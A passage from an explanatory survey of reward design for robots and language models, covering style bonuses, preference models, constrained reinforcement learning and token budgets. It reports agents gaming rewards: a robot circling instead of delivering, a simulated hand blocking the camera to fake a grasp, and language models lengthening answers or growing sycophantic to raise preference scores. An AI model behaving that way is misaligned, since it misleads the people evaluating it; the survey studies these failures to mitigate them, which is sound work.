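Now suppose a designer uses this bonus for a task with an end, such as delivering a parcel, and pays 10 for the delivery. The episode stops when the robot delivers, and so does the bonus. If the robot moves in perfect style, its discounted return depends on when it finishes:

| Delivery | Style | Delivery reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 10 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.4 |
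| At step 100 | 41.2 | 3.7 | 44.9 |
| At step 300 | 61.8 | 0.5 | 62.3 |
| Never | 65 | 0 | 65 |

The robot gets the highest total by never delivering the parcel. For example, it could walk elegantly in circles outside the customer's door. Ending episodes after 1,000 steps would make almost no difference, because later steps contribute less than 0.01 to the total.

Never finishing is worth more than 10 even if the style is poor, as long as the average style score is above about 0.16. The discriminator gives a lower score to a movement that the robot repeats far more often than the recordings do. But by the formula for an ideal discriminator, the movement would have to be more than eleven times as common under the policy as in the recordings before its score fell below that level. If the recordings show only walking, walking in circles may not look unusual.

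Raising the delivery reward too far creates a different problem, because the robot then gains by sacrificing style for speed. At a discount factor of 0.99, delivering one step sooner gains 1% of the delivery reward but loses one step's style reward. If the delivery reward is above 65, that gain exceeds the style reward for even a perfect step. The designer could instead require a minimum average style score. The robot would then have no reason to delay, because lingering wouldn't raise the average.

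Escontrela and colleagues didn't have this problem because their robot had to follow commanded speeds rather than reach a goal. It received both task and style rewards at every step, so it didn't give up any reward by prolonging an episode. A positive bonus can even help in such tasks, since a robot that falls may end the episode and lose its remaining rewards.

This problem predates learned style rewards. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known example in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

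### Rewards for the end of an episode

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed the delay problem in imitation learning without a separate task reward. It studied GAIL, a forerunner of AMP whose discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

In the example, the expert goes from location 1 to location 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never takes the step back, so the reward for that step is about 0. With base-10 logarithms, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for each step from 1 to 2 and 0.48 for the step to the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct path has a return of 0.77 and the path with the loop has a return of 1.06. The direct path would have the higher return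 only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal.

Reversing the sign causes the opposite failure. If the reward is log D, every step gives a negative reward, so the agent can increase its total reward by ending the episode early. A walking robot could do this by falling over. Some methods use rewards that can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that these are mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

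This termination bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step. Since every step earned the same positive reward, Hopper learned to stay upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, and scored higher than behavioural cloning, which did use them.

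Their solution is to extend every episode beyond its end. When the agent finishes, it enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Earlier methods implicitly gave this state a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues mark it with an extra input and let the discriminator learn its reward, as for any other state. If the expert's episodes end in this state and the agent's don't, an agent that reaches it resembles the expert and earns a high reward. The delivery robot would then keep earning a style bonus of up to 0.65 per step after delivering the parcel, instead of losing it.

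Researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People supplied demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. With the always-positive reward and no special handling of absorbing states, the arm failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With learned rewards for absorbing states, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. This remedy requires recordings in which somebody finishes the task, so it doesn't apply to a few seconds of a dog trotting.

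### Features that identify the recordings

A discriminator can use any difference between the recordings and the policy's behaviour, even one unrelated to style. Suppose the motion-capture system rounds positions to the nearest millimetre and the simulator doesn't. The discriminator could then recognise every recording from the rounding alone. It would output −1 for all the policy's movements, which gives a style reward of 0 whether the robot trots or thrashes. The gradient penalty in AMP makes this failure less likely, because separating such similar inputs requires the steep changes in output that it penalises.

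If the robot can control the irrelevant feature, it may imitate that feature instead of the style. For example, if every recording showed a courier in sunlight and the discriminator relied mainly on brightness, a delivery robot could raise its style score by staying on the sunny side of the street. AMP retrains the discriminator as the policy changes, so this advantage should shrink once the robot is in sunlight as often as the courier was. A fixed discriminator would keep rewarding sunlight. The simplest precaution is to remove such inputs from the discriminator, which again requires the designer to know which features matter.

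### A hand that appeared to grasp

Preference models learn from what judges see, so an agent can exploit the limits of their view. In the standard example, from OpenAI's 2017 work on human comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

The preference model predicted the judges' answers correctly here, but the judges had been misled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studies a different kind of error, in which the preference model predicts the judges' answers badly. Collecting more answers can reduce that error, but it wouldn't have helped with the hand, since judges watching from the same angle would have kept approving of the false grasp. The paper notes that judges may also choose options that only appear to match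 their intent, but its experiments don't cover this separate problem.

### Longer answers

Most evidence on how agents exploit preference models comes from language models, where judges compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips. For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The most thoroughly studied exploit is writing longer answers.

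In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes from a technical forum, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. To separate length from other qualities, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the score rose within each group.

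| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the untrained model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last row comes from an experiment that rewarded answers only for how close they came to a target length. Training on this reward worked about as well as training on the preference model. On Stack, for example, the resulting model beat the starting model in 59% of comparisons, against 58% with the preference model. Other language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour long answers. A longer answer can also be better if it contains more information.

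Singhal and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers lost to those from standard training 55% of the time. Subtracting a penalty for length often stopped training from improving the score at all. They also balanced the preference data so that long answers won no more often than short ones. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between score and length, but the preference model then learned very little about what people liked, predicting the judges' choices only 52.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

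### Correcting one bias at a time

Research from 2026 suggests that developers have changed this bias without eliminating it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older preference model, DeBERTa, rewards wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them, sometimes favouring brevity over correctness. Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers as sources of bias.

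Removing one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that preference models rely on several correlated features, each of which carries some information about quality. If a developer corrects for length alone, training puts more pressure on the remaining features. Expressed confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) are the most likely to increase. Similarly, the six-legged robot touched the floor less and swung its legs faster.

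Written principles don't necessarily prevent sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model called Gemma compared answers while following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a preference model with a separate coefficient for each kind of behaviour, and the coefficient for sycophancy was positive. Because the coefficients were visible, the researchers could correct this by requiring undesirable behaviours to have coefficients of zero or below, though this works only for behaviours that somebody has thought to list. Penalising sycophancy made the model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

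### Over-optimisation

The longer an agent trains against a preference model, the more likely it is to find such weaknesses. Measuring this with people would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" preference model. They used its answers to train a second preference model, the proxy. They then trained a language model against the proxy and tracked its score on the gold model.

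The horizontal axis of their curves is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, which measures how far training has changed the model's behaviour. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rises in proportion to the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The score later falls, as further training on the proxy makes the answers worse. Later work found the same shape in methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate preference model doesn't remove the problem.

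Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward and the proxy rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. The proxy kept rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the collapse.

### Stopping each score at its useful level

If a score is informative only up to a certain level, training can aim for that level instead of the maximum. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this with constrained reinforcement learning. It uses the term "proxy point" for the level beyond which true quality falls.

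Their agent was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The reward combined two scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches what a person said next, and the intent score measures whether the line has the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. No people rated the results. "True quality" here means only the average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity, which the agent didn't train on.

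They first trained agents on each score alone, and in both cases quality rose and then fell. They also fitted a surface to the results to estimate quality for every combination of the two scores. Its highest point differed from the pair of peaks found separately, because the scores are correlated and raising one changes the other. Choosing a level for each score in isolation is therefore unreliable.

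Their best method then solved

maximise −KL(policy, starting model)
subject to score_k = θ_k for each score k

where θ_k is the proxy point for score k. The agent has to reach each level while changing as little as possible from the original model. The multipliers can be negative, so if a score goes above its level, training pushes it back down. An ordinary weighted sum would keep raising it.

Over five training runs, this method achieved higher quality than a weighted sum. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the team used ten preliminary runs to find the levels and ten to find the best fixed weights. Training three times as long as planned also did less damage with constraints than with fixed weights, because weights that suit one training length may not suit another. A version that required each score to be at least θ_k did slightly worse, possibly because the intent score kept rising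 past its level. Another version, which maximised both scores up to a cap, did even worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

The levels have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but stop at a lower value. Setting them 10% too high caused the over-optimisation the method was meant to prevent.

Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the levels during training, to avoid the ten preliminary runs. The algorithm chose a pair of levels, trained the agent until it reached them, measured quality and used the result to choose the next pair. This still produced good quality and took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. However, the range of sensible levels was small in this task, so the first guesses may already have included a good pair.

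*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the approach to a single learned preference model. The researchers again had to train several times without limits and compare the results with a gold model. They then used the most cautious level they had found. Both teams needed a better measure of quality than the one they were training on. In practice, that means pausing training to ask people, and if those people share the original judges' blind spot, the measured peak will be in the wrong place.

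## What does each method guarantee?

Pausing training to ask people reveals a problem only after the agent has developed it. A theorem can rule out some problems in advance, but only if its assumptions hold, and a neural network trained on sampled experience rarely meets all of them.

### Weighted sums

If a policy maximises a weighted sum and every weight is positive, no other policy dominates it, so it is on the Pareto front. A policy that dominated it would be at least as good on every objective and better on one, and would therefore have a higher weighted sum. This guarantee can fail if a weight is zero. If close passes have zero weight, for example, the robot might take a route with ten of them when another with the same earnings had only seven.

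Pareto optimality puts no limit on any single objective. The delivery robot has ten close passes per shift at w = 0.99 and none at w = 1.01, and both results are Pareto optimal. Achiam and colleagues found a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and was penalized for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated huge penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

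The best policy for a given weight also solves a constrained problem, but the designer learns the budget only after training. Route A is the best policy at w = 0.5 and has ten close passes. A policy that earned more with ten or fewer close passes would have scored higher than Route A, so no such policy exists.

Training also usually stops short of the maximum score. If the score is ε below the best possible, some other policy might improve objective k by as much as ε/w_k without making any other objective worse. For example, if objective k counts close passes and w_k = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.1 could mean ten avoidable close passes. Nobody can measure the shortfall directly without knowing the best possible score.

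### The duality gap

A Lagrangian method replaces the budget with a penalty, and it is not obvious that this gives the right answer. For each multiplier λ, let g(λ) be the highest penalised score that any policy can get:

g(λ) = max over π of [ J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) ]

The value g(λ) is never lower than the best return within the budget, because any policy within the budget has a penalised score at least as high as its return. The algorithm looks for the λ that minimises g(λ). The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best return within the budget.

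For the delivery robot with a budget of five:

| Multiplier | Route A | Route B | Dock | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The lowest value is 5, at a multiplier of 1. The coin toss between route A and the dock also earns 5 within the budget, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to commit to one route, it could earn at most 4 within the budget, on route B, and the gap would be 1.

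Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. The dock satisfies the second assumption, which is known as Slater's condition. Their proof uses how the best return changes with the budget. If the best return is 0 on a budget of 0 and 10 on a budget of 10, then an equal mixture of the two policies earns 5 on a budget of 5, so the best return there is at least 5. A graph of the best return against the budget therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which is enough to make the gap zero.

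Weights and budgets therefore trace out the same Pareto front. Paternain and colleagues add that a budget has no simple relation to its matching weight, and that the budget is often much easier to specify. A zero gap concerns the value of the solution, not the policy, so the tie at a multiplier of 1 remains.

With a neural network, the gap is no longer exactly zero. Suppose the network can imitate any policy closely enough that its action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ε in every state. The value that the multiplier search finds is then lower than the true optimum by at most

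(B₀ + ΛB) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ is the largest possible main reward per step, B is the largest constrained reward per step, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tighter budget. If B₀, B and Λ are all 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 2, when the highest conceivable return is 100.

But Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks can't imitate every policy. Many output only the average, and sometimes the width, of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. If route A were a sharp left turn and the dock a sharp right turn, a bell curve couldn't make both turns likely without also making the robot likely to go straight ahead. The theorem about the training algorithm also assumes that the algorithm gets close to the best policy for every multiplier, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't ensure.

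In a test of the theory on a small grid with two bridges, the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Solving each penalised problem exactly practically eliminated the gap. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened it, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn the task.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies within a range and the policy has to meet its limit in the worst case. The gap is positive, but it falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for robots that train in a simulator because their designers often want a limit to hold for a range of floors and motors.

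### Limits during training

A zero gap says nothing about the policies that the agent tries on the way, which matters if a robot learns outside a simulator.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) comes with a bound that applies after every update:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ M / (1 − γ)²

- J_C(π_new) is the expected discounted cost of the updated policy, and d is the budget.
- δ is the size of the trust region.
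- γ is the discount factor for the cost.
- M is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy over the old one in any state, ignoring its sign.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require making δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would barely progress. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, the bound also doesn't account for the error from estimating costs and advantages from a limited number of runs.

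Achiam and colleagues therefore added practical safeguards. If an update takes the policy so far over the cost limit that no permitted step can fix it, the next update only reduces the cost, regardless of the effect on reward. They also applied the limit to a stricter cost, which adds to the original a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. In their simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

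An ordinary Lagrangian method guarantees that an agent stays within its limit only once training has converged. In the same experiments, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. The constrained quantity then rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler agent within its limit but greatly reduced its reward.

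Even the guarantee at convergence has conditions. Tessler and colleagues proved that their method, RCPO, converges with probability one to a policy within the budget. The proof assumes that any policy whose discounted penalty can't be reduced by small changes is already within the budget. That assumption is plausible for torque, since a robot can always use less, but three of their six robots still finished slightly over the limit.

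Several limits at once are harder to meet. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ball to roll in a circle with one limit on leaving the area and another on speed. They combined four learning algorithms with four ways of handling the limits. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the average cost ended above at least one limit. Eleven of these were over by less than 25%, but the worst reached 4.5 times its limit. Their convergence theorem bounds the gradient of the cost, so it shows that training approaches a point where the cost stops changing much, but the cost at that point could still be above the limit.

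### One policy instead of an average of many

Many convergence theorems for Lagrangian methods apply only to a random mixture of all the policies from training. The mixture's expected return and costs are close to the best possible, but the single policy that the designer installs may be far over budget. For example, the delivery robot's policy is far over budget if training stops on route A.

Last-iterate guarantees apply only to the final policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) surveys the theory. The proofs for early methods showed only that they converge eventually, while those for later methods also gave convergence rates. Many of the later proofs assume that an episode could begin in any state, which for the delivery robot would include starting a shift in the middle of a road.

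*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption. Like CAPQL, its algorithms add a bonus for randomness, and the faster versions also shrink the multiplier slightly at every update. The table shows roughly how many policy-gradient evaluations the algorithms need to bring the final policy within ε of the best return and of every limit.

| Procedure | Evaluations | Increase if ε is halved |
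|---|---|---|
| Solve each penalised problem accurately before changing the multiplier | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Update the policy once per change of multiplier | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| The same, starting from an accurate solution to the first problem | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |

An earlier method without the assumption about starting states needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ evaluations and covered only episodes of limited length. On a problem with two actions and a limit, a standard Lagrangian method oscillated, while Lu and colleagues' method settled on the solution. Their proofs cover policies stored as tables and policies whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, but not deep networks.

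### What an average permits

The coin toss meets the average budget of five, even though half its shifts have ten close passes.

An average budget limits how many shifts can go far over it. Since a shift can't have fewer than zero close passes, an average of five means that at most half the shifts can have ten or more, and at most a tenth can have fifty or more. A designer who needs a stronger guarantee has to set a stricter requirement, which usually lowers earnings.

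| Requirement | Best policy | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 5 close passes | A on half the shifts, dock on half | 5 |
| More than 5 on at most 10% of shifts | A on 10%, B on 90% | 4.6 |
| Worst 10% of shifts average at most 7.5 | A on 5%, B on 95% | 4.3 |
| Never more than 5 in a shift | B | 4 |
| No close pass at any moment | Dock | 0 |

The requirement in the second row is a chance constraint. The third row limits the conditional value at risk, a measure of tail risk that averages over the worst shifts. A limit that must hold on every shift is an almost-sure constraint, because it must hold with probability one. The last row is a per-step constraint, and it makes the robot useless because both routes involve some close passes.

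Limiting bad shifts doesn't automatically limit the average number of close passes. The policies in the second and third rows average 5.5 and 5.25, more than the coin toss does. A designer who cares about both bad shifts and the average has to set a limit on each.

The phrase "with probability one" can also mislead by itself. In the theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, it applies to a long-run average, so a robot can make ten close passes every other day and still satisfy the guarantee.

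The designer can sometimes enforce a per-shift limit with the usual algorithms by changing the cost. The cost could be 1 for any shift with more than five close passes and 0 for any other, with a budget of zero. At a multiplier above 6, route A then scores less than 4, so the robot chooses B, which no penalty per close pass could make it do. Slater's condition fails here because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover this case, even though the duality gap is zero. If the robot could change course during a shift, its state would have to include the number of close passes so far.

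Another approach limits a cost's average and spread together. By Cantelli's inequality, a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ has at most a 10% chance of reaching a level L if μ + 3σ ≤ L. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* builds this kind of constraint into a version of CPO. Because the rule works for any distribution, it can be stricter than necessary. For example, the delivery robot could meet a limit of a 10% chance of six or more close passes by taking route A on 10% of shifts and B on the rest, but the rule would allow A on only about 0.4% of shifts.

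Per-step limits need a different method because the robot has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. It has to predict which actions will still let it avoid a violation later, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prediction.

### Checking a budget by testing

The designer can test the finished policy regardless of what theory guarantees about training. If the robot breaks a rule on a fraction p of shifts, the probability of no violations in n independent shifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So after 300 shifts without a violation, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 shifts without a violation.

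The shifts have to be independent. Three hundred shifts on one street in one dry month share the same weather, roadworks and regular pedestrians, so they contain less information than 300 independent shifts would. The result also applies only to the distribution of situations in the test, so it provides no evidence about a street festival if none took place.

Testing several policies and keeping one that passes also weakens the conclusion. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies that each break the rule on 1% of shifts, tests each on 300 shifts and installs one that had no violations. The chance that at least one policy passes is 63%. The designer should choose the policy first and then test it on new shifts.

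Checking an average precisely takes many shifts. The coin toss has a standard deviation of five, so after 300 shifts the 95% margin of error on its average is about 0.6 close passes. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 9,600 shifts. Rare disasters make an average even harder to check. A robot might have four close passes on a normal shift but, once in a thousand shifts, get stuck circling in a crowd and have 2,000. Its true average would be about 6, which is over the budget, but there is a 74% chance that a test of 300 shifts would miss the fault and give an average of 4.

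### Imitating a demonstrator

For demonstrations, the best-developed guarantees concern behavioural cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier the same year. Suppose a trip lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the network chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then

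cost of the learner ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The other comes from the consequences of a mistake, because a robot that has strayed off the pavement may never see a familiar situation again and could go wrong at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost could be as high as 10, a tenth of the maximum for a trip. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples this bound. The bound is tight, since errors do grow this way on some tasks.

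Ross and colleagues reduce the growth by asking the demonstrator for corrections. In their algorithm, DAgger, the robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives itself while the demonstrator labels each situation with the right action. The robot adds these labels to its data, retrains and repeats the cycle. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

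If the courier could always steer the robot back within a couple of steps, u might be 2, and the extra cost in the example would be at most 0.2. But if one wrong turn puts the robot in a canal, u can be as large as T, and the corrections don't improve the bound. The method also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and a robot that can safely make mistakes while it learns.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning without corrections is often better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed the loss that most people already use, −log π(a|s), and looked at whole trips instead of single steps. Let R be the range of possible total rewards for a trip and n the number of demonstrated trips. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, with probability 1 − δ,

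shortfall in return ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of policies that the learner could choose between. The length of the trip doesn't appear, except through R. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 trips would bring the shortfall below 10% of R. A neural network can represent far more policies than that, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error scales than for choosing n.

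Foster and colleagues get the improvement by bounding the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator at any point in the trip. The loss on a trip is at most R, however many errors it contains. The old argument instead multiplies the error rate per step by the largest loss that could follow each error. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agree with the theory: after they adjusted the rewards for length, imitation was no worse on longer episodes.

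They also prove that corrections can't improve on this rate in general, even when the demonstrator can recover from any mistake. But their result depends on three assumptions:

- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If each step has separate parameters, the quadratic growth returns and corrections can help.
- The demonstrator is deterministic. If the courier sometimes goes left around a bench and sometimes right, doubling the length of the trip can require four times as many demonstrations.
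- One of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's. This fails if the courier slows down because of a child's voice and the robot has no microphone.

These bounds hold for any reward function within the range, including ones nobody wrote down. If the courier rarely brushes past people but stops at the bakery, a successful clone will do the same. The bounds don't apply to AMP, where training makes the policy resemble the demonstrations less whenever doing so raises the task reward enough. The style score is therefore no better protected than any other term in a weighted sum.

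### What comparisons reveal about a reward

If people answered unlimited questions about pairs of clips and their answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, the answers would determine the difference between any two clips' total rewards, but not the reward for each step.

If all the clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises every total equally, so the preference model predicts the same answers, but the agent may behave differently. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step is worth 10 over an endless episode, as much as the reward for delivering a parcel in the earlier example. Two preference models that fit the answers equally well could therefore produce one robot that delivers and another that waits outside the door. Comparing clips of different lengths, or complete deliveries, would distinguish the two models.

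The scale of the learned reward depends on how judges make mistakes. If they chose the quieter shift every time, a larger gap in reward would always fit their answers better, so no finite gap would be right and the answers would establish only a ranking. A ranking is enough for an agent that only has to choose the single best option. But if the designer adds the learned score to a task reward, more careful judges would give style a larger share of the total.

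Pooling answers also removes the record of who gave them. If people choose route A over the dock half the time, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer route A and the other half the dock. A single reward fits both cases equally well, but a compromise that suits everyone in the first case could annoy everyone in the second.

The designer can't tell from questions about single shifts whether someone cares about each shift or about the monthly average, and would have to ask about whole months. The designer also can't infer preferences about route B from answers about route A and the dock, unless the preference model's assumptions about similar routes happen to be right.

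With real data, the answers also cover only behaviour that judges have already seen. No theorem about the fit to these answers guarantees that new behaviour will get the score people would give it.

### What the theorems take as given

Every result here starts from a cost, a set of demonstrations or a set of answers, and none of them shows whether these match what the designer meant. A delivery robot that always passes people at 51 centimetres would make pedestrians unhappy, but its expected cost is zero, so it meets every budget in the table above, including the per-step one. It would also complete 300 or 300,000 test shifts without a violation.

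To discover this, the designer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the definition of a close pass, such as complaints or interviews with people on the route. A better theorem or a longer test wouldn't reveal it, because both use the same definition. Similarly, someone who never saw the original recordings could watch the robot imitate the courier and ask why it keeps stopping at the bakery.

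## How are these methods used to control the length and conduct of language models?

Developers train language models to reason by letting them write out their working before they answer. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns the same terminal reward whether the model wrote 500 tokens of working or 15,000, but the extra tokens cost money and keep the user waiting. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 15,727 tokens on competition problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Many experiments on length start from this model, called R1-1.5B below.

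### Scoring answers against each other

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and answer i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

where r_i is its reward. This score is the answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group instead, which avoids the cost of a critic.

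If all four answers are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if one answer is ten times as long as another.

The standard version of GRPO slightly influences answer length, as an unintended side effect of averaging over the tokens in each answer. Averaging divides a long answer's advantage across more tokens, so training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short wrong one. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

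### A token budget

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a budget B for the average number of tokens and look for the highest accuracy within it. Because the budget applies to the average, hard questions can use more tokens than easy ones. A developer who instead penalized every token by a fixed amount would have to guess that amount.

An answer of L tokens has the cost

c = max(0, (L − B) / B)

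and its reward is r − λc, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch of answers, the multiplier changes by the usual Lagrangian rule, with an added ceiling Λ:

λ ← λ + η (average length / B − 1), kept between 0 and Λ

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and training cuts off every answer at 4,000.

| Answer | Reward | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
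| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 − λ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −λ | −0.5 | −1.5 |

If λ rises above 1, a short wrong answer receives a higher reward than a correct 4,000-token answer, so training can reward the model for giving up. To prevent this, λ has a ceiling of B / (cap − B), which is 1 in this example.

The cost is also clipped so that it can't go below zero. Otherwise, answers under budget would earn a bonus, and the wrong 100-token answer would have a cost of −0.95. At λ = 0.6 it would earn 0.57, compared with 0.4 for the correct 4,000-token answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried an unclipped cost with a budget of 1,500 tokens, and the model soon began giving extremely short, useless answers. It partly recovered, but finished with lower accuracy and longer answers than the model trained with the clipped cost.

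Clipping can also discourage the best policy within the budget. That policy might use 4,000 tokens on half the questions and almost none on the others. Its average would be 2,000, but LACONIC would still penalise the long answers whenever λ was above zero. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss in expected reward is at most B divided by the cap. Here that is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that accuracy is within 50 percentage points of the best possible. The bound is more useful when the cap is much larger than the budget, and would be about 6 points with a cap of 32,000 tokens.

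### Accuracy and tokens after training

The main test used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of R1-1.5B trained further on mathematics. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly on the first attempt.

| Further training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.06 | 5,176 |
| Plain GRPO | 48.40 | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact (target length) | 44.56 | 3,904 |
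| L1-Max (target length) | 45.42 | 2,231 |
| Efficient-Reasoning (fixed length penalty) | 47.19 | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune (cap lowered in stages) | 49.71 | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.28 | 2,462 |

LACONIC cut the number of tokens by 52% and lost 0.78 points of accuracy. Only L1-Max used fewer tokens, and it lost 5.64 points. Plain GRPO also shortened the answers, probably because training cut them off at 4,000 tokens, so any answer that needed more counted as wrong.

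The average loss in accuracy was small, but the changes on particular tests were larger. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, and by 3 on olympiad problems, while it rose by 4 on a set called Minerva. For a developer who cares mainly about hard problems, the shorter answers therefore came with a larger loss of accuracy than the average suggests.

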